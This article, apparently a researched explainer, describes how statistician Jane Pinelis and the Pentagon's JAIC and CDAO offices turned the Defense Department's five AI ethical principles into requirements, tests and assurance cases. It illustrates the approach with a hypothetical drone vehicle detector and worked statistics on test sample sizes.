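# Jane Pinelis on turning the Pentagon's AI ethical principles into requirements and tests

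## The five principles and Pinelis's part in applying them

Jane Pinelis is a statistician who led the testing of artificial intelligence at the central AI office of the US Department of Defense from January 2020. From 2022 she led its work on AI assurance, the process of giving those affected by an AI system arguments and evidence that it meets its requirements and the department's ethical principles. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, adopted five such principles in February 2020. In shorthand, they are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department calls the policies and practices meant to put them into effect Responsible AI (RAI). Pinelis worked on how an engineer, a tester or a commander could tell whether a particular system meets the principles.

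### The text and its origin

The department's leadership asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee then chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethics principles for AI in both combat and non-combat use. Over 15 months the Board held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tried the principles against realistic scenarios in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise. The Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, contains the five principles and twelve recommendations for carrying them out. The recommendations include benchmarks for the performance of AI systems, with comparisons to human performance, and stronger testing procedures. The Board also recommended classifying AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that immature or dangerous applications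 would get the most scrutiny.

The department adopted the principles on 24 February 2020, under Secretary of Defense Mark Esper. In its announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, it assigned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the central AI office where Pinelis had just started work, to coordinate implementation. The adopted wording differs from the Board's in places, and some of the differences affect what a tester could later require of a system.

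The *responsible* principle requires department personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The Defense Innovation Board had also made people responsible for "outcomes", a word the department left out. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Board reasoned that commanders and operators can answer for a system only if they have adequate information about its behavior, relevant training and awareness of the situation. It compared this to informed consent.

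*Equitable* commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The Board had written "avoid" instead of "minimize", and had tied the bias to inadvertent harm to people. It did not use the word "fair" because the armed forces want an unfair advantage over their adversaries. It also did not regard all bias as bad, since a targeting system should be biased toward targeting combatants and against targeting civilians. Its main concern was non-combat uses, such as a promotion tool that learns from past promotions and repeats any faults in them.

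*Traceable* means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The methods, data sources and design documentation must be open to audit. The Board had said "technical experts", but the department changed this to "relevant personnel", which is broad enough to include operators and commanders.

The *Reliable* principle requires each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses". The capability's safety, security and effectiveness will be "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" for as long as it exists. This is the only one of the five principles that mentions testing, as was also true in the Board's draft.

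The last principle, *governable*, requires the department to design and build AI capabilities that fulfill their intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and let someone disengage or deactivate them if they show unintended behavior. The Board had explicitly mentioned escalation and specified that the disengagement could be human or automated.

Testers can start testing *governable* almost immediately, by trying a system's shutdown function to see whether it works. *Traceable* leads to documents that an auditor can request. *Responsible* and *equitable* are harder to test, because "appropriate" judgment and "minimized" bias can't be measured until someone specifies what an operator must know before using the system, or how much bias is too much.

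### From a need to a fielded system

That person normally works inside the department's acquisition process, the long procedure it uses to obtain equipment and software. The Board's supporting document outlines the procedure as it stood in 2019 under DoD Instruction 5000.02, but describes the outline as "grossly oversimplified".

The process starts when a military organization identifies something its forces cannot do well enough. A first requirements document describes the missing capability, and officials compare possible solutions and plan how to develop and test one. For AI, the Defense Innovation Board notes that planners must already know about the data sources and their quality, how people will work with the system, and which actions the system may and may not take. During the prototypes and demonstrations that follow, officials also check the requirements, which should be "technically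 achievable, affordable, and testable". The department then asks companies for proposals and awards a contract for full development. The contractor builds the product, testers examine it, and the department fields it, first on a limited scale and then, if the results justify it, in full. Support can last for decades after that.

Most of this sequence involves test and evaluation (T&E), which means measuring what a system does under stated conditions and judging the results against its requirements. Developmental testing takes place while a model or component is still being built, and the results go back to the developer. Operational testing has users operate a realistic system in mission conditions to see whether it accomplishes the mission. A system can fail operational testing even if its model did well in developmental testing. For example, a model might find nearly every vehicle in a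 set of stored images but raise so many false alarms in the field that analysts stop looking at them.

Instruction 5000.02 predates the principles and gives them no place in the sequence, but it is not difficult to see where they could enter. Take a system that marks vehicles in drone video for an analyst:

| Step | What the department does | Where a principle could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Describes the capability its forces lack | *Reliable*: state which vehicles, terrain and sensors the system is for, and what decisions its output will feed |
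| Requirement | Sets out what the product must do | *Governable*: the analyst can switch the marking off. *Equitable*: a limit on errors that would put civilians at risk |
| Contract | Agrees with a company on what it will deliver | *Traceable*: the company hands over records of its training data and design |
| Test | Compares the product with the requirements | *Reliable* and *governable*: measure errors within the defined use, and try the shutdown with real analysts |
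| Fielding and support | Approves use, then maintains the system | *Responsible*: a named official approves on the evidence, and users have training. *Reliable*: retest when the model or the terrain changes |

The second row matters most. Testers judge a product against its requirements, so if nobody has written one for *equitable*, the product cannot fail for being inequitable. The contract matters almost as much, because a company that never agreed to deliver its data records has little reason to produce them when a tester asks two years later.

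AI also makes the procedure itself harder to carry out. The Board asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government, to assess how well the department could test AI. MITRE found that many AI capabilities in development had minimal or no tools to support testing. Because AI systems depend heavily on data and do not always behave the same way twice, MITRE wanted testing to cover everything from data collection to long-term support. This blurs the line between developmental and operational testing. Commercial practice was only partly useful as a model. Companies routinely try a new AI model on some of their live users and compare the results, but MITRE judged that this would expose warfighters to unnecessary risk.

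The 2019 outline is now partly out of date. In November 2025 the department announced changes to how it buys weapons and services, which the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Directory*, called the biggest in 60 years. The changes put speed of delivery first and favor off-the-shelf commercial products, which the Board had left out of its outline because different rules govern them.

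### A tester's career

Pinelis came to the principles from operational testing, where she has spent most of her career. She earned her doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan in 2009. According to AIAA's *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a biography from her time at the JAIC, her specialties include the design of experiments and causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from correlations. At the Marine Corps' operational testing organization, she led the design and analysis of a much-publicized study of the effects of women joining combat units. At the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, she later managed a team that helped the department's operational test office adopt statistical methods.

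The Marine Corps study turned a contested question about people and values into an experiment, with measurements that both sides could inspect. Pinelis later asked something similar of the JAIC's products, though she has not drawn the comparison herself in her public statements on the principles.

Her first AI post was at Project Maven, a Pentagon program to bring machine learning, especially object recognition in imagery, into military operations. As its first director of test and evaluation, she ran developmental testing of models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and language processing. Her team devised the metrics and used the test results to recommend to leaders which models to field. She also oversaw operational testing and tests of how people and the models worked together.

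According to ExecutiveGov, Pinelis became the JAIC's first chief of test and evaluation in January 2020. The department adopted the principles the following month, and the JAIC hired Alka Patel to lead its ethics work. Pinelis's job and Patel's were separate but overlapped from the start. Pinelis joined the first group in the JAIC's Responsible AI Champions pilot, which trained staff from different disciplines in the ethical use of AI. She told FedScoop in 2020 that her staff had tried to "build ethics into every piece of the test and evaluation process". Few JAIC programs were then mature enough to have gone through the full range of tests, so her statement described an aim more than an established practice.

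### One chief for testing and ethics

The JAIC joined the two jobs in January 2022 by creating the post of chief of AI assurance, with authority over the heads of T&E and responsible AI. It gave the post to Pinelis. DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'* quotes Sarah Flaherty, a JAIC spokeswoman, who said that one goal of the merger was the "operationalization of the Responsible AI principles through a robust assurance process". This meant that the staff who interpreted the principles and the staff who ran the tests would answer to the same person, who would have to show that the product followed the principles.

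The arrangement makes sense on its merits. Ethics staff who work apart from testers can write guidance without ever learning whether a system follows it, and testers who work apart from ethics staff will measure whatever the requirements happen to contain. Pinelis gave a further reason in her own statement to the outlet: a warfighter, an acquisition official and an allied government each need different evidence before they will rely on a system, and the combined office could fit its arguments to each. (Her preferred name for the result is "justified confidence", meaning confidence that rests on evidence.)

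Staffing may also have contributed. Patel had left by October 2021 and Pinelis had announced her departure from the testing job in December, so both posts under the new chief lacked permanent heads. Pinelis took the assurance post part-time while working as chief AI engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does much of its work for the military.

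Later in 2022 the department absorbed the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), where Pinelis stayed on as chief of AI assurance. CDAO's slides from that August, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), still show AI assurance as one unit made up of T&E and responsible AI.

Pinelis has since left the department. *Jane Pinelis* (December 2024), a biography from the CDA Institute, a Canadian defense think tank, describes her as chief AI engineer in the laboratory's applied information sciences branch. An undated biography from CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the same position. The Org's directory entry, *Yevgeniya Pinelis*, has the headline "Chief Scientist, Special Operations", but its text still calls her chief AI engineer. The newer title may be right, but this kind of directory is weak evidence for it.

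### Her thesis, and the record behind it

At a General Services Administration event on 12 August 2020, six months after the department adopted the principles, Pinelis called ethical requirements "very qualitative". Her staff had to translate them into something "very objective, very quantifiable for each product", she said in remarks reported by Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020). She did not expect the department to move toward wider uses of AI "until we've figured out how we can quantify and test" whether it was keeping to its principles.

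That thesis rests on a thin record of short quotations in the trade press, one long interview, remarks at events and a few podcasts, including TechSequences' *Building Trust in AI Systems* (2023) and ChinaTalk's hour-long *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?* (August 2023). Most of her statements on the principles date from 2020 to 2022, when she spoke as an official about her own program and had reason to present it well.

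Her office and colleagues wrote at greater length, and their documents are easy to mistake for hers. CDAO's information sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (July 2022) includes a signed quotation from Pinelis about giving different stakeholders different levels of assurance. The sheet also calls the five principles "a necessary north star" that is not enough alone. She would very probably agree, but that statement is unsigned and comes from the office.

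## Writing requirements from the principles

A requirement that a model find at least nine in ten vehicles is much easier to test than a duty to take "deliberate steps" against bias, which almost any effort would satisfy. Pinelis described this gap in August 2020 and attributed it to "the nature of ethics," Nextgov reported. She expected her testers to close it one product at a time.

### Why each product needs its own requirements

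The JAIC's products had little in common. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's JAIC Says It's Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020) lists software that predicts engine failures for Special Operations Command, a tool that predicts supply problems for Northern Command, and support for crews fighting fires in California. The JAIC was also helping to develop a sensor pod that would let a Reaper drone keep watching its targets after losing the link to its ground station.

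One limit on bias could not cover all of these. Bias in the engine software might mean that the model predicts failures well for one type of engine and badly for another. Bias in the drone's sensor might mean that the model finds vehicles in open desert but misses them in towns. The consequences of an error differ too. A false alarm about an engine leads to an unnecessary inspection by a mechanic, while a false alarm from a drone can put a stranger under suspicion. Even the off switch needs a separate requirement for each product. Maintenance staff can close the engine software at any time, but nobody on the ground can send a stop command to a drone that has lost its link, so the requirement has to specify what the drone does on its own.

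Pinelis's office therefore judged each product by its mission. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), a set of slides from October 2021, described a testing process that staff could tailor, with each step scaled to what the mission required. The CDAO later took the same approach in its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of questions and software tools for project teams. The toolkit left many performance measures and thresholds to those teams, because they understand their own projects.

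Letting projects set their own thresholds creates two problems. The team that knows a product best also gains most from an easy threshold, and outsiders find it hard to compare thresholds that differ from project to project. The CDAO seems to have recognized the first problem, since it planned another tool to make someone accountable for how projects set their thresholds.

Progress was slow. In the same 2021 slides, Pinelis still listed responsible AI among the "unsolved" challenges of testing. In August 2022, CDAO's head of testing closed remarks at a conference by asking the audience which metrics the department should use to measure AI performance.

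### The DevSecEthOps loop

Pinelis called building ethics into development "DevSecEthOps". The word adds ethics to DevSecOps, a common way of making software in which developers, security staff and operators work together in short cycles. In older methods, each group finished its part and passed the product on. According to MeriTalk (2020), she used the word when answering a question about managing ethics, so it is probably a nickname for an approach. The two press accounts of her talk still give enough detail to follow the steps.

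The loop begins with the team collecting user, security and ethical requirements before anyone builds a model. Three months earlier, the JAIC had described similar aims for Pinelis's testers. They were to help design projects to reduce ethical concerns "from the outset" and to sort the conditions of use into ethical classes that would shape both design and evaluation. A model that sorts spare parts would presumably have to meet less strict requirements than one that watches a village.

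A company then builds a model and submits it to a test harness, software that runs the model against a fixed set of tests and reports the results. The JAIC had bought its first harness for a logistics project. The company sees the results, changes the model and submits it again. Pinelis told the August audience that "you keep iterating until the product is good enough". The model must reach that point before it moves on to tests inside a larger system, with users, and under mission conditions. The cycle can start again after those tests, because she also wanted developers to be able to change a finished product.

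The main advantage over a linear process is that testers find problems earlier. If they discover in the last month that a model misses vehicles in towns, the developer may need new training data and the program may have no money left for it. The problem costs much less to fix if they find it in the second week.

The loop's weakness is that a harness returns results only for what it measures, such as accuracy, which makes it more urgent to translate ethical requirements into numbers. If nobody has turned a requirement into a measurement, the fastest iterations leave it out, and the developer spends months improving everything else. The team also needs to define "good enough" before the iterations begin. Otherwise, it will tend to stop when time runs out. Pinelis was under time pressure, and she told the same audience that testers must not take so long that a system "becomes irrelevant to the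 warfighter".

### Training people to write them

Collecting ethical requirements at the start takes people who can recognize them. The JAIC tried to train such people in 2020 through its Responsible AI Champions pilot. Alka Patel led 15 staff from the center's main functional areas, including Pinelis, through nine weeks of classes, group discussions and case studies.

The participants were to work out how the principles applied to their own jobs and then teach their colleagues. The JAIC said they were also helping to define the principles "substantively and through engineering practices", which is close to the translation Pinelis described about a month later. It made sense to train contracting officers and testers together because they would notice different omissions in a draft requirement. The JAIC called the pilot a success and cited very positive feedback from participants, but that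 feedback is weak evidence that any product got better requirements.

### Five requirements for a vehicle detector

The system that marks vehicles in drone video can show what such requirements might look like. The example and its figures are hypothetical, and neither Pinelis nor her office published them. The model draws a box around each vehicle on the analyst's screen.

In its toolkit's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the CDAO tells teams to start with operational requirements, translate them into functions, and then translate each function into technical specifications. Here the operational requirement is that analysts notice vehicles on a supply route in time to report them. The function is to mark vehicles with boxes in live video. The specifications depend on a defined use, which is marking cars and trucks in daylight color video from a drone flying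 at 3,000 to 5,000 meters over a desert and a neighboring area of farmland with villages. The analyst decides what to report, and nobody may use the boxes to aim a weapon.

| Principle | Requirement | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliable* | Within the defined use, the model misses at most 10% of vehicles and raises at most six false alarms per hour of video | Run the model on video in which people have already marked the vehicles, and count its errors |
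| *Equitable* | The miss rates in the desert and the farmland differ by at most 5 percentage points | Count the errors separately for each region |
| *Traceable* | The developer records the source, date, place and labeling of every training image | Pick 50 images at random and follow each one back to its source |
| *Responsible* | A named officer approves the use in writing after a briefing on the error rates, and every analyst passes a course on the model's limits | Read the approval, question the officer and inspect the course results |
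| *Governable* | An analyst can turn the boxes off within two seconds without losing the video | Time analysts as they do it during a realistic shift |

The miss rate is the number of vehicles the model overlooks divided by the number present. Suppose the test video shows 900 vehicles in the desert and 100 in the farmland. The model misses 45 in the desert, or 5%, and 35 in the farmland, or 35%. Because most of the vehicles are in the desert, the overall miss rate is only 8% (80 out of 1,000), which meets the limit on misses. But the gap between the regions is 30 percentage points, six times what the *equitable* requirement allows.

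The gap matters ethically because the farmland is where people live. An analyst who does not know about a family's car cannot warn a commander that civilians are nearby. The CDAO's toolkit covers the same problem in general terms, with a question about what a team has done to keep error rates consistent across "imbalanced groups".

The developer could now close the gap in several ways, some of them bad. One is to make the model worse in the desert. If the miss rate there rose to 32%, the gap would shrink to 3 points, and only the limit on overall misses would rule this out. A more tempting fix is to lower the confidence threshold for drawing boxes in the farmland. The model would then miss fewer vehicles but mistake more sheds and carts for trucks, so the villagers would face more false alarms. Someone has to decide which error is worse for the villagers, because no measurement of the model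 can settle that. The toolkit suggests that teams consider a procedure for such ethical tradeoffs.

### Numbers, documents and people

*Reliable* is the easiest principle to turn into numbers, because errors can be counted. Timing the shut-off is just as simple, but it covers only part of *governable*, which also requires a system to detect and avoid unintended consequences. Pinelis wanted tools to "remind the human" when a model does not suit certain inputs, according to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*. For the vehicle detector, another requirement could be a warning whenever the drone leaves the permitted altitudes or the light is too dim. That warning is easy to build and test. A warning about a kind of truck that was not in the training data is much harder, because the developer can't list in advance everything the data leaves out.

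*Equitable* can be measured once someone has chosen the groups to compare, and the result depends largely on that choice. A model could perform equally well in the two regions, and so meet the requirement in the table, but still overlook motorcycles or do worse in winter.

For *traceable*, an auditor can report that 48 of 50 images had a complete record, but that figure covers only the paperwork. The principle also calls for "appropriate understanding" among relevant personnel, which the auditor must assess by talking to them.

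*Responsible* depends most on people. A signature doesn't prove that an officer exercised appropriate judgment, so someone has to ask what the officer knew and considered. Human-systems integration, the study of how people understand, use and control a system, can supply some measurements. In her 2021 slides, Pinelis linked this work to all five principles and wrote a user's needs in the first person, including the need to make "good decisions about where and how to use this system". Her list of things to examine included over-trust, complacency and "off-label" use. Testers could plant wrong boxes in the video and count how often analysts accept them. A high count would be good evidence that the analysts are not exercising much judgment, though a low count would not prove that they will exercise it in combat.

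Pinelis expected testers to do only part of this work. In May 2022 she told an Atlantic Council panel that many of the tasks in the department's upcoming plan for responsible AI overlapped with testing, while others fell to people who develop and buy systems or work with allies. "Responsible AI is, kind of, everybody's job in the department," she said, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022). A team testing the vehicle detector could therefore return full results on *reliable* and still have little to report on *responsible*.

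### What the numbers can miss

Pinelis has said that her testers' job is to make sure AI systems do what they are supposed to do and nothing they are not supposed to do. Johnson (2025), as the CDAO's chief of responsible AI, described his own field in almost the same way and added that warfighters should trust the systems. Both descriptions leave open who decides what a system is supposed to do and whether that decision is sound.

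A critic can apply this point to the vehicle detector. Somebody chose the 10% limit, perhaps because the best available model could meet it, and the word "reliable" does not imply that number. Once the limit is in the specification, though, it looks like a technical fact. The detector could also meet all five requirements while serving an operation that should never have begun. On this view, translating the principles into numbers replaces an ethical question with an easier one that can be answered very precisely.

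In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) distinguish verification, which checks whether a technology meets its specifications, from validation, which checks whether those specifications serve the user's goals. A system can pass both and earn trust that it will behave predictably. For weapons, they argue, commanders also need confidence that the system will act in line with ethical values. People develop that kind of confidence in each other by knowing what the other person believes and cares about, and it is much harder to develop toward a machine.

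The CDAO accepted part of this criticism in its July 2022 information sheet on testing for responsible AI, which circulates in an unofficial copy on GitHub that names Diane Staheli as the contact. It told programs that there would be no "magic 'RAI' numbers to set requirements against" and that even a program that followed the principles had no guarantee. Testing would build "part of the case", and programs would have to combine it with other methods and sources of evidence. The CDAO also called the principles interdependent in operation. In the vehicle detector example, a program could easily game the limit on the regional gap if there were no limit on misses, and an officer who does not understand the error rates can make little use of them.

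This is compatible with Pinelis's phrase "very quantifiable" from two years before, though it sounds more cautious. She wanted numbers for each product, and the office rejected a number that would certify any product as responsible. The office also wanted programs to treat responsible AI just like requirements for performance, reliability and safety, which involve judgment too. Engineers who set an acceptable failure rate for an engine are deciding how much risk a crew should bear, yet few people think they should stop measuring failures. Critics can at least dispute a written limit of 10% because it is specific.

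The reply is weaker on whether to build or use a system at all. The sheet is advice for programs, which exist because someone has decided to build something. It would help if testers compared an AI system with the alternatives, including a human doing the same task, as Regan and Davidovic propose. If analysts working alone miss only 9% of vehicles, a model that passes its test with a 10% miss rate gives the department little reason to accept its other risks. But testers making this comparison would still be assuming that someone should watch the route.

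Pinelis left that decision to others. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that her organization "doesn't dictate policy on AI", though it joined many of the discussions. In September 2020 she told reporters that if a project came near the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, the right people were in place to "raise their hand". But according to the JAIC's acting director, the directive does not govern systems unrelated to weapons, so it may well not cover a detector that only informs an analyst.

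The toolkit now covers some of this. In it, the CDAO asks teams to assess risks to society and to human and civil rights, and lists avoidance as a possible response, which could mean dropping the project. The people who make this assessment are normally the ones who want to build the project. The department still offers the toolkit as a way to put its AI ethical principles into practice, but its requirements have become easier to set aside. Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute if it slows AI down, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

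## Testing the system and arguing that it is fit for use

Once a team has written its requirements, testers have to find out whether the system meets them. Pinelis outlined the department's approach at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop in June 2021. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, she named four kinds of test: tests of the algorithm on reserved data, tests of integration with other systems, tests of integration with people, and operational tests.

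Pinelis told FedScoop that few JAIC programs were mature enough in 2020 to go through all four. So when the JAIC wrote in May of that year that its testers performed algorithm, system and operational testing "on every AI product", it was probably describing a plan.

### The algorithm on held-back data

Testers begin with the model alone and run it on data that the developer did not use to build it, because a model that had only memorized its training examples would otherwise score well. For FERET, a NIST evaluation of face recognition, the organizers gave researchers one set of images to develop their algorithms and withheld another for supervised tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, gives 10 to 30 percent as the usual share of data to hold back.

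Testing on held-back data can still produce a misleading score. If the training video and the test video come from the same flights, they show almost the same scenes, and testers learn little about how the detector will perform on next month's flights. If the test data differ too much from the training data, the model may fail without the testers learning why. In *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides with lessons from its own test work, CDAO advises testers to save some data for later because their first split will almost certainly be wrong.

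In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), Jon Elliott, the CDAO's chief of T&E under Pinelis, listed what the office's tools could measure at this stage. The list includes accuracy and speed, bias in the data, resistance to deliberate attacks, performance on altered data such as blurred images, and confidence calibration. For example, if a detector reports 80% confidence that each of 100 boxes contains a vehicle, about 80 of them should contain one.

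These results mainly help show whether a system meets the *reliable* and *equitable* principles. They can also help with the *traceable* principle, since some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Bill Scherlis of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, warned the NIST workshop that explanations in ordinary language can make a model look more robust than it is.

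A model can also fail because it was trained to do well on the wrong measure. The guidebook describes a hypothetical system that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer only for detecting attacks, training will push the model to raise the alarm whenever a reading is ambiguous. It might detect every attack in the test data and still be useless, because troops can't put on masks every hour for false alarms.

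### Integration with other systems

The model is next tested as part of the larger system. In her October 2021 slides, Pinelis divided this work into functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. Reliability here means the probability that a system performs correctly for a specified time, a narrower meaning than in the department's principles. Interoperability means that systems from different manufacturers can exchange information, and compatibility means that they can run in the same environment.

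The vehicle detector could pass its algorithm test but fail the system test because the drone compresses its video before sending it, which blurs small trucks. The boxes might also reach the screen two seconds late and surround empty road. In either case, the system would fail the *reliable* principle. If the command to turn off the boxes also froze the video, the system would fail the *governable* principle.

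Security problems are easy to miss when different offices test different parts of a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both groups could approve the robot even though an attacker could make it move dangerously by placing a specially designed image in front of its camera. The paper's contributors, including Elliott, come from the CDAO, MITRE and Pinelis's laboratory.

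Developers can limit such failures by pairing the model with a simpler, more dependable one and adding a monitor that switches between them. This helps make the system *governable*, but testers must also check that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works, and that the backup can perform the task.

### Integration with people

Pinelis was particularly interested in the people who use the system. At an October 2020 webinar of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she said that designers often automate tools to help people but that "it's important as well to consider how the humans might behave". According to CSET, she wanted that behavior to be consistent with ethical principles. In June 2022 she told another audience that people wrongly expect AI to reduce the human role. Defense News reported her view that human factors matter more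 in decisions when people use AI.

The vehicle detector shows why this could be true. Analysts search the whole image when they work without it, but with it they spend much of a shift judging its boxes. They may stop looking where there are no boxes, and so miss the same vehicles the model misses.

Other testers had similar worries. Participants in a January 2021 workshop considered neglect of the human element the greatest challenge in developing AI and autonomous systems, according to *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), the workshop report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory.

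Pinelis's slides arrange the things to test around four steps of a decision: observe, orient, decide and act. Testers would ask whether users know the system's limits, whether they rely on it too much or too little, and whether they can take back control. The 2025 guidebook draws on later CDAO work to turn 13 such concepts into advice. For example, testers should measure users' awareness of the situation with more than the users' own reports, and assess training with ordinary troops instead of engineers or "golden" crews.

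These tests provide most of the evidence for the *responsible* principle and for the part of *traceable* that concerns people's understanding of the system. They also show whether someone under pressure can use the controls that *governable* requires. In a typical failure, an analyst who passed the course on the model's limits still accepts a box the model has wrongly drawn around a shed at the end of a ten-hour shift.

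### Operational tests

Operational tests put all of this into a realistic mission against a realistic opponent. Pinelis proposed running smaller, more frequent "tactical" tests before the formal one, each stressing one aspect of the mission. For the detector, one test might add dust, and another might include an opponent who covers trucks with netting.

In her slides, she also treats decision making as part of performance and distinguishes perceptual, procedural and executive decisions. An analyst makes a perceptual decision about what an object is, a procedural one about how to track and report it, and an executive one about whether to keep watching the route or move the drone. A team that only counts boxes would not notice if the other two kinds of decision got worse. In an operational test, the detector fails if analysts report vehicles too late for anyone to act, even if every box was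 correct.

The tests are relevant to *reliable* because they cover the whole defined use, and to *responsible* and *governable* because they show how people make decisions and intervene during a mission. Pinelis said in her slides that testers "cannot test for everything" and that failures need to be "graceful". A detector fails more gracefully if it removes its boxes and displays a warning when the picture deteriorates than if it keeps drawing boxes in the wrong places.

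### Why testers cannot try everything

A short calculation shows how quickly the amount of testing grows. It uses standard statistics and an invented example, and neither Pinelis nor her office published it. Suppose each trial is one flight over the supply route, and a trial fails if the analyst overlooks a convoy. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

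A detector that fails on 5% of flights has about a 4.8% chance (0.95<sup>59</sup>) of completing 59 flights without a failure, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. If the detector being tested succeeds on all 59, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 flights without a failure.

That result holds only for the conditions of the flights. Two kinds of light, two kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather make twelve combinations, and testing each one separately takes twelve times as many flights.

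| Failure rate to rule out | Flights without a failure, one combination | Twelve combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 |
| 5% | 59 | 708 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

The 95% confidence from these 708 flights applies only to each combination separately. If the true failure rate were 5% in all twelve, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them passed by luck. Reaching 95% confidence in all twelve claims together takes 107 flights per combination, or 1,284 in total. A good system can also fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1%, a system has only a 55% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure.

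The trials must also be independent. A thousand frames of the same truck provide little more evidence than one trial, so a large video collection may be much less informative than its size suggests.

Designed experiments, which Pinelis recommended at the NIST workshop, reduce the number of tests needed by varying several conditions in one plan. If testers fly each of the twelve combinations ten times, they can compare 60 desert flights with 60 farmland flights, then sort the same 120 flights by light and again by weather. Three separate experiments with groups of the same size would take 360 flights. Testers can reduce the number further by leaving out some combinations and estimating their results from the rest.

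Flying 120 tests instead of 708 relies on assumptions. Testers use the 120 flights to build a statistical model of how each condition affects performance, then use the model to predict performance in combinations they did not test. This does not establish a failure rate below 5% in every combination, as the 708 flights could. If dust and dim light each do little harm alone, the model may predict little harm from both together. But the two together could make mud-colored trucks almost invisible to the detector, and testers would miss this if their plan left out that combination.

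The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that designed experiments assume a system's output changes smoothly between test points, but a small change in input can sharply alter a machine learning model's output. The experiments therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. The department recommends using the experiments to measure average performance and searching separately for the worst cases, choosing each new test in light of earlier results. In her 2021 slides, Pinelis had already called extending test results to new conditions "difficult to impossible", though Elliott's version ten months later has only "difficult".

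### Justified confidence

Somebody has to decide whether to use a system that testers have only partly explored. Pinelis's answer was AI assurance, which uses both arguments and test evidence to show that the system meets its requirements and the principles. Elliott summarized this as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022) reports Pinelis as saying that no system would be perfect, but each had to be "an asset and not a liability".

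Pinelis avoided the word "trust" because it has "something like 300 definitions", most of them very qualitative, as she explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’*. She used it only for allies' trust that the United States would not field systems that kill friendly troops, and for warfighters' trust in their equipment, which she measured by reliance: "literally will the person use it".

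Testers can observe reliance, which gives it an advantage over surveys, since a soldier may praise a system in a survey and then switch it off on patrol. But reliance doesn't show whether a soldier's confidence in the system is justified, and soldiers may use a system because they have orders to. At the NIST workshop, a panelist pointed out that users can trust a system that does not deserve it.

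Suppose an analyst relies on the detector equally in the desert and the farmland, accepting 95 of every 100 boxes in each. If 96 of every 100 boxes are correct in the desert but only 70 in the farmland, the analyst accepts at least 25 wrong boxes per hundred in the farmland. Testers therefore need to compare reliance with performance in each condition. In the guidebook's terms, trust is properly calibrated when the two match. Pinelis's slides list both over-trust and under-trust, so she very probably saw reliance as one measurement among several.

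### Evidence for a soldier, a buyer and an ally

One reason Pinelis gave for combining testing and ethics in one office was that it could fit its arguments to each audience. In her 2022 statement to FedScoop, now hosted by DefenseScoop, she added that the office could use mathematical reasoning and "qualitative logical arguments" as well as formal tests. She did not list what each audience should get, but the different decisions they make suggest an answer.

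A soldier has to decide immediately whether to trust a box. Error rates for the local terrain and practice with typical mistakes help more than a long test report. A buyer has to decide whether the product meets the contract, and so needs results for every requirement and access to the underlying data. An ally may have troops on the road that the drone is watching. Its officers would want evidence about mistaken identification and who can stop the system, and they may have to judge the system without seeing classified results.

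### An assurance case

An assurance case organizes such material into an argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Pinelis's 2021 slides list assurance cases among the frameworks then in development and credit the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a department center for test statistics and a British defense laboratory. Johnson later described the CDAO's toolkit as a way to document an assurance case.

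In the version by Kapusta and colleagues, the main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists. For the vehicle detector, the team could divide this into smaller claims, as in the following hypothetical sketch.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds enough vehicles in both regions | The held-back video resembles what drones will record on the route | Error counts for each region, and records of where and when the video was made |
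| Analysts reject most wrong boxes | Analysts who catch planted errors on realistic shifts will catch most real ones | Results from ordinary analysts, including at the end of long shifts |
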